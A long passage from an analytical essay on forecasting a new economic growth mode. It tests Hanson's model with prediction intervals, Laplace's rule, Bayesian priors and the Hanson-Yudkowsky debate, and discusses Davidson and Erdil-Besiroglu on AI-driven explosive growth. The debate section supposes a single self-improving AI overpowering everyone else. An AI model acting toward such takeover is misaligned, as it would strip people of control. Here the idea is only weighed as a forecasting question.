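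With only two cases, a 95% interval is very wide. An 80% interval from the same two numbers runs from a 51-fold to a 680-fold speed-up, close to the 95% interval from all three. So if Hanson's figures for farming and industry are accurate, they favour a large speed-up but can't exclude a small one with much confidence.

The method would have been little help to a forecaster in 1700 who had only two speed-ups to work from, 7.3 doublings for hunting and 7.9 for farming. The 95% interval for the next doubling time would have run from about 18 days to 455 years. Industry's doubling time falls inside that interval, whether we use the fitted 6.3 years or the observed 15, but almost any substantial acceleration would too.

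### Ratios that share a doubling time

Each speed-up is a ratio of two estimated doubling times, and neighbouring ratios share one, so the speed-ups are not the independent, exact measurements that the prediction interval assumes. Farming's doubling time, which Hanson puts at 909 years, is the denominator of the speed-up from hunting to farming and the numerator of the speed-up from farming to industry. If the true figure is longer, the first speed-up was smaller than Hanson thought and the second was larger by the same factor.

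If farming's doubling time were about 1,190 years, both human speed-ups would be about 189, and the 95% interval from those two cases would shrink to a single point. A modest revision to one rough estimate should not make the next speed-up perfectly predictable. Rounding also affects the interval, which is 0.9 to 39,000 using Hanson's figures rounded to a tenth of a doubling, but 0.5 to 68,000 using his doubling times directly.

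The geometric average of the three speed-ups depends only on the first doubling time divided by the last (34 million years for animal brains divided by 6.3 years for industry), because the doubling times in between cancel when the ratios are multiplied. Hunting and farming lasted longest in human history, but their growth rates affect only how closely the speed-ups agree.

The narrow 95% interval in the preferred fit, a 48-fold to 650-fold speed-up, depends on a starting date for human growth that the population data can't settle. In that fit, hunters doubled every 224,000 years. If their expansion began 200,000 years ago, they would have doubled every 22,000 years, and the three speed-ups would be 10.6, 4.6 and 7.2 doublings. The average would still be about 7.5 doublings, but the 95% interval would run from a 180-fold slowdown to a 5.5-million-fold speed-up.

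### How long a mode lasts

To estimate timing, we again count in doublings of output and ask how many more industry will last. Laplace's rule can give different answers from the same evidence, depending on how we divide time into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil 2022) illustrates this with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If we treat the decade as one trial, the rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will be quiet too. If we treat each year as a trial, the chance falls to 52%.

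They avoid the problem by assuming that events can happen at any moment, at an unknown average rate λ, and by choosing starting beliefs about λ that don't depend on the unit of time. We can apply the same method to growth modes by counting doublings instead of years.

Hanson's two fits estimate that hunting lasted 8.7 or 8.9 doublings of world output and farming 7.5 or 7.6. The calculation here uses 8.9 and 7.5. Industry had produced more than nine doublings by 2000, and world output has doubled about once since, so industry has lasted at least 10 doublings. If a mode is equally likely to end at any point, however long it has already lasted, the number of doublings follows an exponential distribution. The chance that a mode lasts beyond x doublings is then e^(−λx), where λ is the rate at which modes end per doubling.

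For a given λ, the probability of hunting ending at 8.9 doublings is proportional to λe^(−8.9λ), and that of farming ending at 7.5 to λe^(−7.5λ). Industry hasn't ended, so it contributes only the chance of lasting this long, e^(−10λ). Multiplying the three gives

λ² · e^(−26.4λ)

The exponent 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far. We also need a prior belief about λ. A common choice when we know nothing about a rate is the Jeffreys prior, which here is proportional to 1/λ. Under this prior, a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 is as plausible as one between 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the likelihood by 1/λ gives λe^(−26.4λ), which describes how plausible each rate is given the record.

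Industry survives another x doublings with probability e^(−λx), so we multiply by that and add up over all possible rates. The area under a curve of the form λe^(−aλ) is 1/a². Before the multiplication a is 26.4, and afterwards it is 26.4 + x. Dividing the second area by the first gives industry's chance of survival, and the chance that it ends within x further doublings is

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

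This comes to 14% for two doublings and 47% for ten, with a median near 11 doublings. The world economy has doubled every 20 to 30 years since 1900, according to *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021). At that pace, the median is 220 to 330 years away, and the chance of a transition within a century is between 21% and 29%.

Laplace's rule, applied to the same two transitions, gave a 35–41% chance for the next century. Most of the difference arises because Laplace's rule adds an imaginary success to the record and the Jeffreys prior doesn't. Sevilla and Erdil also recommend adding one in their general formula, so that it still works when nothing has happened yet. Doing so here changes the square to a cube, raises the chance for two doublings from 14% to 20%, and brings the median forward from 11 doublings to 7, or by about a century.

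Such choices matter less with larger samples. In one example, Sevilla and Erdil consider the chance of Chile going seven and a half years without another strong earthquake. With the last three earthquakes, their method gave 38%, while Laplace's rule, applied month by month, gave 24%. With the last fourteen, going back to 1906, their method gave 44% and Laplace's rule, applied year by year, gave about 40%. Like the three-earthquake sample, Hanson's record of growth modes has two complete gaps and one unfinished gap.

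### The shape of the distribution

The assumption that a mode is equally likely to end at any point strongly affects the forecast. It implies an exponential distribution, in which a mode that has lasted ten doublings is as likely to end in the next moment as a new one. One alternative is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond x doublings falls as a power of 1 + x instead of exponentially. The risk of ending then falls as the mode ages, and after ten doublings it is one eleventh of what it was at the start. A mode that has already lasted a long time should therefore be expected to last much longer, which gives the forecast a very long tail.

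We could also assume that the lengths of modes follow a bell curve around a typical length. This is closer to how Hanson reasons when he asks at what point industry will have produced as many doublings as hunting or farming did. Under this assumption, industry is already old, and its chance of ending rises with each further doubling, at least for a while.

| Assumed distribution of lengths | Ends within 2 doublings | Ends within 5 doublings | Median further doublings |
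|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 48% | 70% | 2 |
| Exponential | 14% | 29% | 11 |
| Pareto | 5% | 10% | 175 |

All three rows use the same lengths for hunting and farming, the same ten doublings for industry, and standard priors meant to express ignorance. At 20 to 30 years per doubling, the median date for the next transition is about half a century away in the first row and several thousand years away in the last.

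The Pareto result is hard to take literally, because 175 doublings would multiply world output by about 5 × 10^52, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Physical limits would end industrial growth long before that, though a faster mode would not necessarily follow. The closeness of the two lengths, 8.9 and 7.5, gives the bell curve some support. If lengths followed an exponential distribution, two of them would be this similar only about 9% of the time. This evidence is weaker because Hanson took both lengths from curves he fitted to the data. The exponential distribution is a reasonable compromise, but we have almost no way to check it against the record.

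A constant risk also means that the forecast gives no warning that a transition is near. In about 1700, someone using the same method, who knew that hunting had lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5 so far, would have put the chance of farming ending within one more doubling at about 6%. Several doublings earlier, the figure would have been slightly higher.

### Hanson's dates and his test on older data

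Hanson's own dates for the next transition show the same sensitivity. In his preferred fit, the dates based on hunting and farming were 1976 and 1996 when he counted doublings of total output, and 2067 and 2075 when he counted doublings of each mode's own term. The plain sum of exponentials, with doublings of total output, gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and, if industry lasted as long as the growth of brains, 2162. With the two brain-based dates from the preferred fit, there are ten dates spread over two centuries, and three had already passed when Hanson published them.

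The missed dates count against any claim that modes end on schedule, but they are not strong evidence against growth modes. Given the lengths of the hunting and farming modes, a third mode would have about a 39% chance of lasting at least ten doublings under the exponential distribution and about a 19% chance under the bell curve.

The later dates also depend on a growth rate that the world has never had. In the preferred fit, industry begins to dominate in 2020, and Hanson then assumes that its term doubles every 6.3 years until it has doubled as many times as an earlier mode did. Seven and a half doublings take him to 2067. If the term instead doubled every 20 years from 2020, roughly the recent pace of world output, the same counts would give about 2171 and 2198, so much of the case for a transition this century depends on the faster rate.

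Hanson's models did better in his test on data up to 1900. Output growth in the twentieth century averaged 3.7% a year, and the two fits had forecast 3.6% and 3.1%. Extending the growth rate of 1870 to 1913, with De Long's correction for new goods, would have given about 2.8%. Both models beat that extrapolation because they projected that growth would keep speeding up.

But industry was well under way by 1900, so the models only had to forecast the rest of a transition from its first half. Even then, the preferred fit dated industry's takeover forty years later than it did with the full data, and Hanson concluded that estimates of timing "seem less reliable than growth rate estimates". If the model can be decades off about a transition already in progress, its dates for one that hasn't started deserve very little weight.

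### Davidson's ignorant forecaster

Someone who distrusts every pattern in the record still has to give some probability. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), the analysis behind the estimates that Karnofsky reports, works out how such a person might forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for the same money or less. He imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort has gone into AGI and that it has not yet succeeded.

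Laplace's rule gives this forecaster a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks that is too high, because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. He replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, which is the chance of success one would have assigned to the first year of work before seeing any results. After looking at other ambitious research goals and transformative technologies, he favours a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

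That starting value affects the forecast more than the failures observed since. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, a first-trial probability of 1/X becomes 1/(X + n) after n failures. A value of 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 364 after the 64 years to 2020, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 9%, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives about 1%. Davidson also measures trials in researcher-years, which raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and in computing power, which raises it to 15%. Weighing these versions together, he reaches central estimates of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible ranges of 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

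AGI and a growth transition are different events, and these figures deliberately ignore what AI systems can already do, but Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule also applies to growth. When applied to doublings of output, the rule assumes an even chance that the first doubling of the hunting era would end in a transition, which few people would accept. If we start from 1 in 20 instead, the two transitions in 26 doublings give a 28% chance of another within the next five. Starting from 1 in 100 gives 11%, while Laplace's rule gives 41%. The two transitions raise the estimate in every case, but it still depends on the starting value.

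In a second report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks how likely world output is to grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At 30%, output doubles about every 2.6 years, so this is a much lower threshold than Hanson's. Davidson describes two groups of forecasters, both more confident than he thinks the evidence allows.

The first group extends the steady growth of income per head since 1900. Some of its statistical models forecast average growth of about 2% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of about 1%, which puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations away. Davidson points out that these models assume a constant long-run growth rate, so they would rule out a lasting acceleration whatever the older data looked like. In a survey of experts, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth per head would average below 5%. But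 the respondents were shown growth rates only from 1900 on, and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

The second group extends the acceleration of the last ten thousand years, as Roodman's curve does. In Davidson's run of that model, the median year in which growth passes 30% is 2043, with an 80% interval from 2034 to 2065. Because the model overstates recent growth, Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual rate of about 3%, which moved the median to 2082, with an 80% interval from 2035 to 2870. Giving less weight to ancient data moves the median to about 2090. The forecast of explosive growth by 2100 holds if he drops all data from before 1300, but not if he drops all data from before 1600.

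Davidson places what he calls the ignorance story between these groups. On this view, we don't know why growth accelerated in the past, or why it has been steady in the richest countries for over a century, so we should neither confidently expect another acceleration nor rule one out. Davidson thinks readers who accept Hanson's growth modes should hold this view. He thinks the timing of such breaks may follow no pattern, and that the few known examples probably wouldn't reveal one if it existed. He also rejects the objection that nobody can see what would cause another break, because people in 1600 couldn't have foreseen industry either.

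Davidson gives more weight to a theory in which growth accelerated because a larger population produced more ideas. But his argument seems right to me for someone without a theory they trust. It supports taking a faster growth mode seriously, but not any of Hanson's particular numbers.

### A faster mode, its date and its speed

The small sample best supports the claim that a faster growth mode is possible. Twice, a growth rate that had lasted for thousands of years turned out not to be the maximum. Those two cases refute the rule that long-lasting growth rates never change, but they can't show that a faster rate will follow industry's. Hanson thinks the economy would very probably hit physical limits within a few decades of the next transition. He therefore expects the series to end soon, and the question is whether one more transition will come first.

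To add this possibility to the timing model, suppose we start with a 20% chance that industry is the final mode, the upper figure Davidson uses for AGI being impossible. Industry has lasted ten doublings, which was certain if it is the final mode but had only a 39% chance of happening otherwise. This raises the probability that it is final from 20% to 39% and lowers the chance of a transition within five more doublings from 29% to 18%.

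The date is much less certain. Before any allowance for a final mode, the chance of a transition within five doublings ranged from 10% to 70%, depending on the shape of the distribution we assumed for mode lengths. Those estimates justify paying attention to the possibility of a transition this century, but not calling it likely.

If another growth mode arrives, the past transitions support a forecast that the economy will grow much faster than it does now, but not that it will double every two weeks. Using only the two human transitions and the observed 15-year doubling time for industry, the prediction method gives about an 88% chance that the new economy grows by more than 30% a year, but only about a 21% chance that it doubles in between a week and a month, Hanson's range from 2008. Both probabilities also assume that the speed-ups to farming and industry were draws from the same distribution,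 and that the next one will be too. If the two speed-ups had unrelated causes, they can't be used as a sample to forecast the next.

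## Whether past transitions need a common cause

Only some regularities give us good reason to expect the next case to be like the earlier ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called these regularities projectible, and in 1955 he illustrated the difference. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, the next piece probably will too, but if one man in a room is a third son, that gives us no reason to think the man beside him is also one.

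Goodman's best-known example shows that observations alone can't tell us which regularities are projectible. Call an object "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green", we expect emeralds first examined from 2050 on to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect them to be blue. Goodman's solution was to trust words that people have long used to make successful predictions, which favours "green". Another common answer appeals to causes, since traces of chromium make emeralds green whatever the date.

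"Growth mode" does badly by Goodman's standard because the term had no record of successful predictions when Hanson proposed his model. He knew of nobody who had formally described long-run growth as a sequence of exponential modes. The same history fits other descriptions that lead to different forecasts. Farming and industry each made the economy grow at least fifty times faster, but each also gave people much more energy, first from crops and draught animals and then from coal. If we project the speed-up, we expect the next great change to bring far faster growth whatever it consists of, but if we project the energy, we expect this only if the change brings a cheap new source of power. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what caused the speed-ups.

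### How much similarity can show

Past transitions are a good guide to the next one if a single process produced them and still operates. Their similarity is weak evidence of a single process. If Hanson could have noticed five different regularities, two unrelated speed-ups would produce a match as striking as that between farming and industry about 48% of the time. Even if a common process guaranteed such a match, the match would be only about twice as probable with a common process as without one (a Bayes factor of about 2). On that assumption, someone who initially gave a common process a 20% probability should raise it to about 34%.

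The prediction also requires the process to continue, and similarity among past transitions can't show that it will. *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024) compares inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. A geneticist who experiments on flies of one race can draw statistical conclusions only about that race, but will usually extend them to the whole species or to other insects. Statistics gets the geneticist to the island, and knowledge of the subject gets them to the far bank. Prediction intervals for the next speed-up cover only the statistical part, and only knowledge of how economies change could justify applying them to a new transition.

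Scientists who extrapolate from one population to another usually know something about the causes involved. The philosopher Daniel Steel, quoted in Reiss (2017), uses "extrapolation" for inferences that start with a known causal relationship in one population and draw a conclusion about it in another. For example, a toxicologist who knows how a chemical damages a rat's liver can check whether human livers work the same way. Hanson's forecast has no such starting point, because historians still dispute what caused farming and industry.

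### Scale as a common cause

Hanson does suggest a cause that would explain why faster growth didn't begin earlier. His simplest explanation is that a new mode cannot work in an economy below a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variation, people discover new modes by trying things, and the number of attempts is proportional to the size of the economy. In both versions, growth under one mode eventually makes the next one possible, so the same process could well produce another transition.

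The minimum-scale version doesn't predict when the next transition will happen, because nobody knows how large an economy the next mode requires. Hanson's timing forecasts assume that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next arrives, but a minimum scale doesn't imply this. The economy needed to develop the knowledge for farming and the one needed to support industry's density of specialists could have differed in size by any ratio. The theory is also hard to test, since we can call the economy's size at each transition the minimum, whatever it was.

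Regional history offers a partial test. Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, and found that the larger ones had developed more advanced technology by about 1500. This supports a general effect of scale on invention. But industry began in Britain and the Netherlands, although China and India had far larger populations. A defender of the threshold explanation can reply that density or technology mattered more than population size, which Hanson's wording allows. But if the threshold can be in size, density or technology, almost any outcome would fit the explanation.

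The version with attempts makes a clearer prediction. If each unit of output brings the same chance of discovering a new mode, we can add up the output between past transitions to see how much a transition usually takes. The table does this with Roodman's series and a 230,000-year doubling time for hunting. Its unit is world output in the year 1700.

| Period | Total output |
|---|---|
| Hunting, to 10,000 BC | about 1,400 |
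| 10,000 BC to 1700 | about 850 |
| 1700 to 2019 | about 5,700 |

The totals for hunting and farming are surprisingly close, though the hunting era lasted more than a hundred times as long, and this counts in favour of the idea. But the world has since produced more than twice as much as in both earlier periods together, without another transition. The chance of such a long wait is (2,250/7,950)², or about 8%, by the method used above for the lengths of modes. The median date for the next transition would have been in the early 1950s.

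An 8% chance is mild evidence against the simplest version of Hanson's idea, and the figure depends on very rough data. Each new mode may be harder to find than the one before, which would explain the wait, but then we couldn't say anything about timing without knowing how much harder the next one is. A theory in which attempts grow with the economy makes a transition this century almost certain only if the difficulty stays the same, and the record since 1700 gives some reason to doubt that it has.

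Hanson is more specific about the two human transitions in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008. He thinks farming began when people had accumulated enough skill in managing plants and animals to live in one place. He guesses that the key to industry was networks of science-like specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He doubts that scientific thinking was enough by itself, since it had appeared in many earlier times and places without much effect.

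These explanations each involve a threshold, but different things reach it. Other explanations have even less in common. Many archaeologists think the warmer, more stable climate after the last ice age made farming possible, and Goldstone attributes industry to an unusual combination of circumstances in Britain. If both are right, the two transitions had separate causes, and neither cause is a reason to expect another transition. Hanson's account is more useful for forecasting because it describes a process that could repeat, but its usefulness isn't evidence that it is true.

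### Does "phase" assume too much?

Some forecasters call the eras of hunting, farming and industry "phases" and the changes between them "phase transitions". In physics, a phase transition is a change such as water freezing, and the same laws explain it every time. Brian Holtz objected to the word "phase" in an online discussion of growth forecasts with Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the work on Laplace's rule described earlier. Holtz thought the word made it seem that a law governed what might be three loosely related periods. He argued that two events could be equally important without a common mechanism behind them. He suggested "epochs" or "periods" instead, as words less likely to mislead.

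Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last, either. Even a forecast that nothing will change needs a model. Economists often model output as a product of labour, capital and technology, and assume that technology improves at a steady rate. Erdil pointed out that growth rates thousands of years ago were so different from today's that such a model can't describe all of history. A model with occasional transitions fits better but needs two or three more parameters.

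He also granted that his forecast didn't contain enough evidence to justify the word "phase". He based the term on other historical evidence, such as the long delay before rapid growth reached China and India, which he thought was easier to explain if a new kind of economy had spread from where it began. He said he was not claiming that the transitions had a common explanation, and that he had used only the number of times output doubled in each era.

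Erdil is right that continued growth at the present rate is a forecast like any other, and that two past changes are a reason to doubt it. But he can't avoid the question of causes by counting only doublings. To estimate how long industry will last from how long hunting and farming lasted, he has to treat all three as draws from one distribution. Holtz's objection applies to that step. A forecaster who accepts the objection can still expect growth to change, but with a much wider range of possible dates and sizes for the change.

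J. Storrs Hall accepts that growth modes exist but doubts that their speed-ups should be similar. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he argues that each mode results from its own feedback loop. Farming let people live in towns, which led to buildings, food storage and more trade. Industry used machines to make more machines. He thinks the next loop would use minds to make minds, and he sees no reason for it to have the same effect on growth as the others.

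Hall also objected that constant speed-ups lead to infinite growth at a finite date. If every mode lasts for the same number of doublings and each is a hundred times faster than the last, their durations might be 100 years, one year, then about four days. Infinitely many modes would fit into just over 101 years. He instead proposed that the speed-ups shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 for farming to 60 for industry and 15 for the next mode. With a speed-up of 15, an economy that doubles every 15 years would start doubling every year.

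He found some support for this figure in information technology. Like Hanson, he noted that scientific publishing had at first grown at the rate the economy later reached, and computer performance was doubling roughly every year. So if a fast-growing way of handling information precedes each new mode, the economy might eventually grow as fast as computer performance. He admitted he had no growth rate for the information technology that preceded farming, which he took to be writing and its forerunners, and called the idea "a shot in the dark".

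Hall's pattern fits the two human speed-ups at least as well as Hanson's does, because a rule can always be made from the ratio of two numbers. The pattern can't continue for long. After a speed-up of 15 times, the next would be about 4 times and the one after that slightly below 1, which would be a slowdown. Hall therefore suggested a curve that levels off at 1. His objection about infinite growth is weak against Hanson, who expects physical limits to end the series soon. But Hall's forecast is about 26 times slower than Hanson's doubling every two weeks, and the record of past speed-ups gives no good reason to prefer either.

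### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether a single AI might suddenly improve itself enough to overpower everyone else. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They disagreed partly about whether the transitions to farming and industry were useful precedents. Yudkowsky asked why those transitions had happened, why they had been similar, and "Are the same causes still operating?" He pointed out that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen without any great change in how housing markets work.

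Yudkowsky thought different problems need different methods. Engineers can calculate the path of the first Moon rocket because they understand every part precisely. He accepted the outside view for projects like building kitchens, where the causes of delay stay much the same. For something new, where the underlying causes have changed, he thought neither method works and the best we can do is reason about the new causes, which he expected to yield only "loose, qualitative conclusions."

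Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone can forecast the size of a change without knowing its cause. Yudkowsky imagined two possible next innovations. He could believe that a series of drugs, each raising IQ by five points, would make the economy double every seven years. He thought an AI able to redesign itself could make it double in much less than a month. Forecasting a doubling time of one month in both cases seemed absurd to him.

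Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional, meaning that it covered whatever innovation came next and did not assume that every innovation would have the same effect. This is fair, since an average across many cases can be useful without being right about each one. But a past average helps predict the future only if future innovations resemble past ones in whatever determines their effect on growth, so Yudkowsky's question about causes applies to the average too.

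Hanson preferred to ask which features of an event matter for a given purpose. He called a description that keeps some features and ignores others an abstraction. For example, a hammer's weight and size matter when we decide whether to carry it in a toolkit, but its length and whether it conducts electricity matter when we decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. He thought the economics of innovation showed that humans, farming and industry were alike in the features that matter for growth. He said that researchers had "vetted over decades" the abstractions he used, while Yudkowsky had invented his own. He called distant events "just the wrong place to try new things" and wanted theories tested on familiar events first.

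Yudkowsky replied that people need some idea of causes before they can choose the right abstraction. We know to check whether the hammer conducts electricity because we know what lightning does. He argued that using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly assumes the conclusion that they will have similar effects. This is Goodman's problem again, and Hanson and Yudkowsky gave roughly the two standard answers to it. Hanson trusted concepts that had worked before, while Yudkowsky wanted a causal reason to apply them to a new case.

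Yudkowsky's own theory was about optimization, his term for searching a vast number of possible designs for the rare useful ones. He argued that for most of history, the search process stayed nearly the same while its products improved. Evolution produced better animals but only rarely changed how evolution itself worked, as it did with sex. People then invented better tools without redesigning the brain. He expected an AI that could rewrite itself to break with everything before it, because it would improve the process of invention directly.

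Hanson reasoned that if changes to the searching process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. But he saw no sign that the arrival of humans had produced a far larger jump than farming or industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers, so writing probably didn't cause the jump that came with farming.

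Yudkowsky argued that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing, because growth in numbers is a poor measure of how fast a search is finding better designs. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves. Evolution would have found a better design while the population shrank. Yudkowsky may be right, but this also makes his theory much harder to test. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky had other data, because otherwise he couldn't see how anyone could have much confidence in the theory.

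Hanson's argument had a similar weakness. Economists had tested their ideas mostly on ordinary growth, not on changes from one growth mode to another, and he granted that the causes of those changes were still in dispute. Yudkowsky asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, could have predicted the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. He also gave a 25% to 50% chance that his series would not continue roughly as before.

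### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and connected it with an idea from economics. In the 1960s, many economists believed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. This pattern, known as the Phillips curve, had formed while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank tolerated more inflation, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. By the 1970s, the US had both high inflation and high unemployment.

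In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may depend on how people respond to that policy, so we can't use it to predict what will happen under another. This is now called the Lucas critique. He thought economists should instead model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and work out the new pattern from that.

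In Yudkowsky's argument, the design of the human brain corresponds to the old policy. People with brains of essentially the same design made all the technological progress in recorded history. They invented farming, science and computers, but couldn't use those inventions to give themselves larger or faster brains. He therefore thought growth rates measured over this period would no longer apply once machines did the inventing and could improve their own design.

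Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers ran on computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and speed would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky didn't believe this literally. He used it to argue that faster researchers should make faster progress, so a doubling would take them less than 18 months. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds, and he found it hard to believe that it would still take 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

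The critique is a strong objection to projecting a specific growth rate when the causes of growth change. But the brain's design can't alone have set past growth rates, since growth sped up enormously with both farming and industry while that design stayed much the same. If the next transition involves a new kind of mind, the closest precedent on Hanson's list is the arrival of humans, and the speed-up for that transition compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population. Farming and industry, which are better documented, would then be less relevant.

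Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's forecasts would prove much too slow. The Lucas critique alone doesn't support this, because growth could slow down as easily as speed up when a past pattern stops applying. He expected faster growth because of a separate argument about faster and better minds. He acknowledged that research may have to wait for experiments and manufacturing, and that complicated models "are hard to fit to limited data". He declined to give a doubling time of his own, and thought that anyone who forecast one of between a month and a year was claiming to know too much. But he admitted that an argument of the form "I don't know, so you can't know either" should be treated with suspicion.

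Hanson has the stronger argument about method, since anyone can invent a theory that explains a few past events and then apply it to the future. But Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the two-week forecast, because a method that works well for ordinary growth can fail when the causes of growth change, and a new growth mode is by definition a large change in how the economy grows. Hanson's theory of scale would answer this critique if it showed that all the transitions followed from something that stays fixed, but he offered it only as the simplest of many possible models.

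### Explosive growth without smooth acceleration

Holden Karnofsky has a different reason to care about causes. His case that growth might become explosive this century relies partly on Kremer's model, in which a feedback loop between people and technology makes growth accelerate smoothly. In Cold Takes, he considers what would remain of his case if better data showed separate growth modes instead.

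Roodman's projection of infinite output around the middle of the century would fail first, since it assumes hyperbolic growth. Karnofsky thinks Hanson's extrapolation could replace it, because it also suggests a dramatic acceleration this century, followed fairly soon by physical limits, though these might come somewhat later, perhaps in the next century. But Hanson's forecast would be weaker because it depends on a common cause that nobody has established, while smooth acceleration has a proposed cause, even if falling birth rates have since interrupted it.

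Karnofsky's theoretical argument would still hold if the past transitions had no common cause. Most standard models of economic growth imply that growth would become explosive if machines could do all the work of both research and production. This follows from the models' assumptions about automation, whatever the shape of growth over the last ten thousand years. Karnofsky does think the overall case would be somewhat less solid without the historical support, because a past acceleration driven by the same kind of feedback is evidence that the models describe something real.

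He also uses history to answer people who say that explosive growth would break a pattern of constant growth, so predicting it requires exceptionally strong evidence. His reply would work almost as well if history consisted of separate growth modes, since growth has not been constant under either account. It assumes much less than Hanson's forecast does, because it doesn't require the transitions to farming and industry to have had a common cause.

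## Weighing the historical series against evidence about AI

A forecaster today can use evidence about AI as well as the growth record. AI able to do most human work is the leading candidate for starting a new growth mode, and researchers can study it directly. Bayes's rule combines the two kinds of evidence. The forecaster takes a starting probability of a transition, or prior, from the historical series, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by a Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence about AI is if a transition is coming than if it isn't.

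The lengths of past growth modes gave a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings of world output, or about 40 to 60 years. That is odds of 14 to 86, or 0.16. Suppose AI had a 60% chance of looking as it does now if a transition is that close, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is the ratio of these chances, 6, which raises the odds to 0.98 and the probability to 49%. If the 10% were 2% instead, the Bayes factor would be 30 and the probability 83%.

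Someone who estimates the chance of a transition per century instead of per doubling starts with a much lower prior. A prior of 3% is generous on that view, and the same two factors raise it to 16% and 48% respectively. The table also includes the priors from the two other distributions of mode lengths.

| Basis of the prior | Prior | After a factor of 6 | After a factor of 30 | After a factor of 1,000 |
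|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting centuries | 3% | 16% | 48% | 97% |
| Pareto distribution | 5% | 24% | 61% | 98% |
| Exponential distribution | 14% | 49% | 83% | 99% |
| Bell curve | 48% | 85% | 97% | over 99% |

With a Bayes factor of 6 for the evidence about AI, the resulting probabilities still range from 16% to 85% depending on the prior, so the choice of prior matters more than the evidence. If the evidence were strong enough for a factor of 1,000, there would be no need to settle how fast hunter populations grew.

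The prior also has to cover the same period as the evidence, and many claims about AI concern the next few years. The method that gives 14% for two doublings gives only about 1.5% for the next five years. Multiplying the odds by 6 raises that to 8%, and multiplying them by 30 raises it to 31%.

Evidence about what AI can do can raise the probability of a new growth mode only so far, because AI might replace most workers without starting one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, report that Davidson gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if developers build sufficiently advanced AI. Someone who agrees with him can't get far above 30% from news about AI's abilities alone. If they start from a prior of 14%, such news can multiply their odds by at most about 2.6. To go higher, they would need evidence about how economies respond to such AI.

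Ege Erdil had applied Bayes's rule himself in the forecast that Holtz criticised. He calculated that it would take a Bayes factor of about 6 to raise the 14% to even odds, and he thought the evidence was far weaker than that. By 2023 he had changed his view, and he and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", though they warned against high confidence. The mode-length method gives roughly 17–24% for the same period, so even odds imply a factor of about 3 to 5. But their forecast is easier to meet, because they count growth as explosive if world output in any one year is more than 30% above its previous peak, whereas a growth mode has to last.

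### If machines can do the work

The idea that machines could transform growth is older than Hanson's model. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, traces it to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. In the same year, the economist and computing pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can, but he expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating greatly. Nordhaus thinks Simon's two predictions conflict, and most growth models support this view.

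In those models, firms can get more capital by reinvesting what they produce, and better technology by paying for research. They can't manufacture people, so labour holds growth back. If AI can replace workers, firms can buy more of every main input. Erdil and Besiroglu write this case as

Y = A·K^β

(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, I is research spending, and K is the capital stock, including the machines that now do people's work. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to capital, λ measures how strongly progress responds to research, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. Growth accelerates if β + λ/φ is greater than 1.

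Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the United States, so doubling research eventually raises technology by 25%. If twice as many machines produce twice as much (β = 1), output rises to 2.5 times its original level. The economy then has more than twice as much to reinvest, so the next doubling comes sooner. With a fixed number of human workers, the exponent on capital is only about 0.3, so the same doubling raises output by 54%, and growth then fades unless the population grows.

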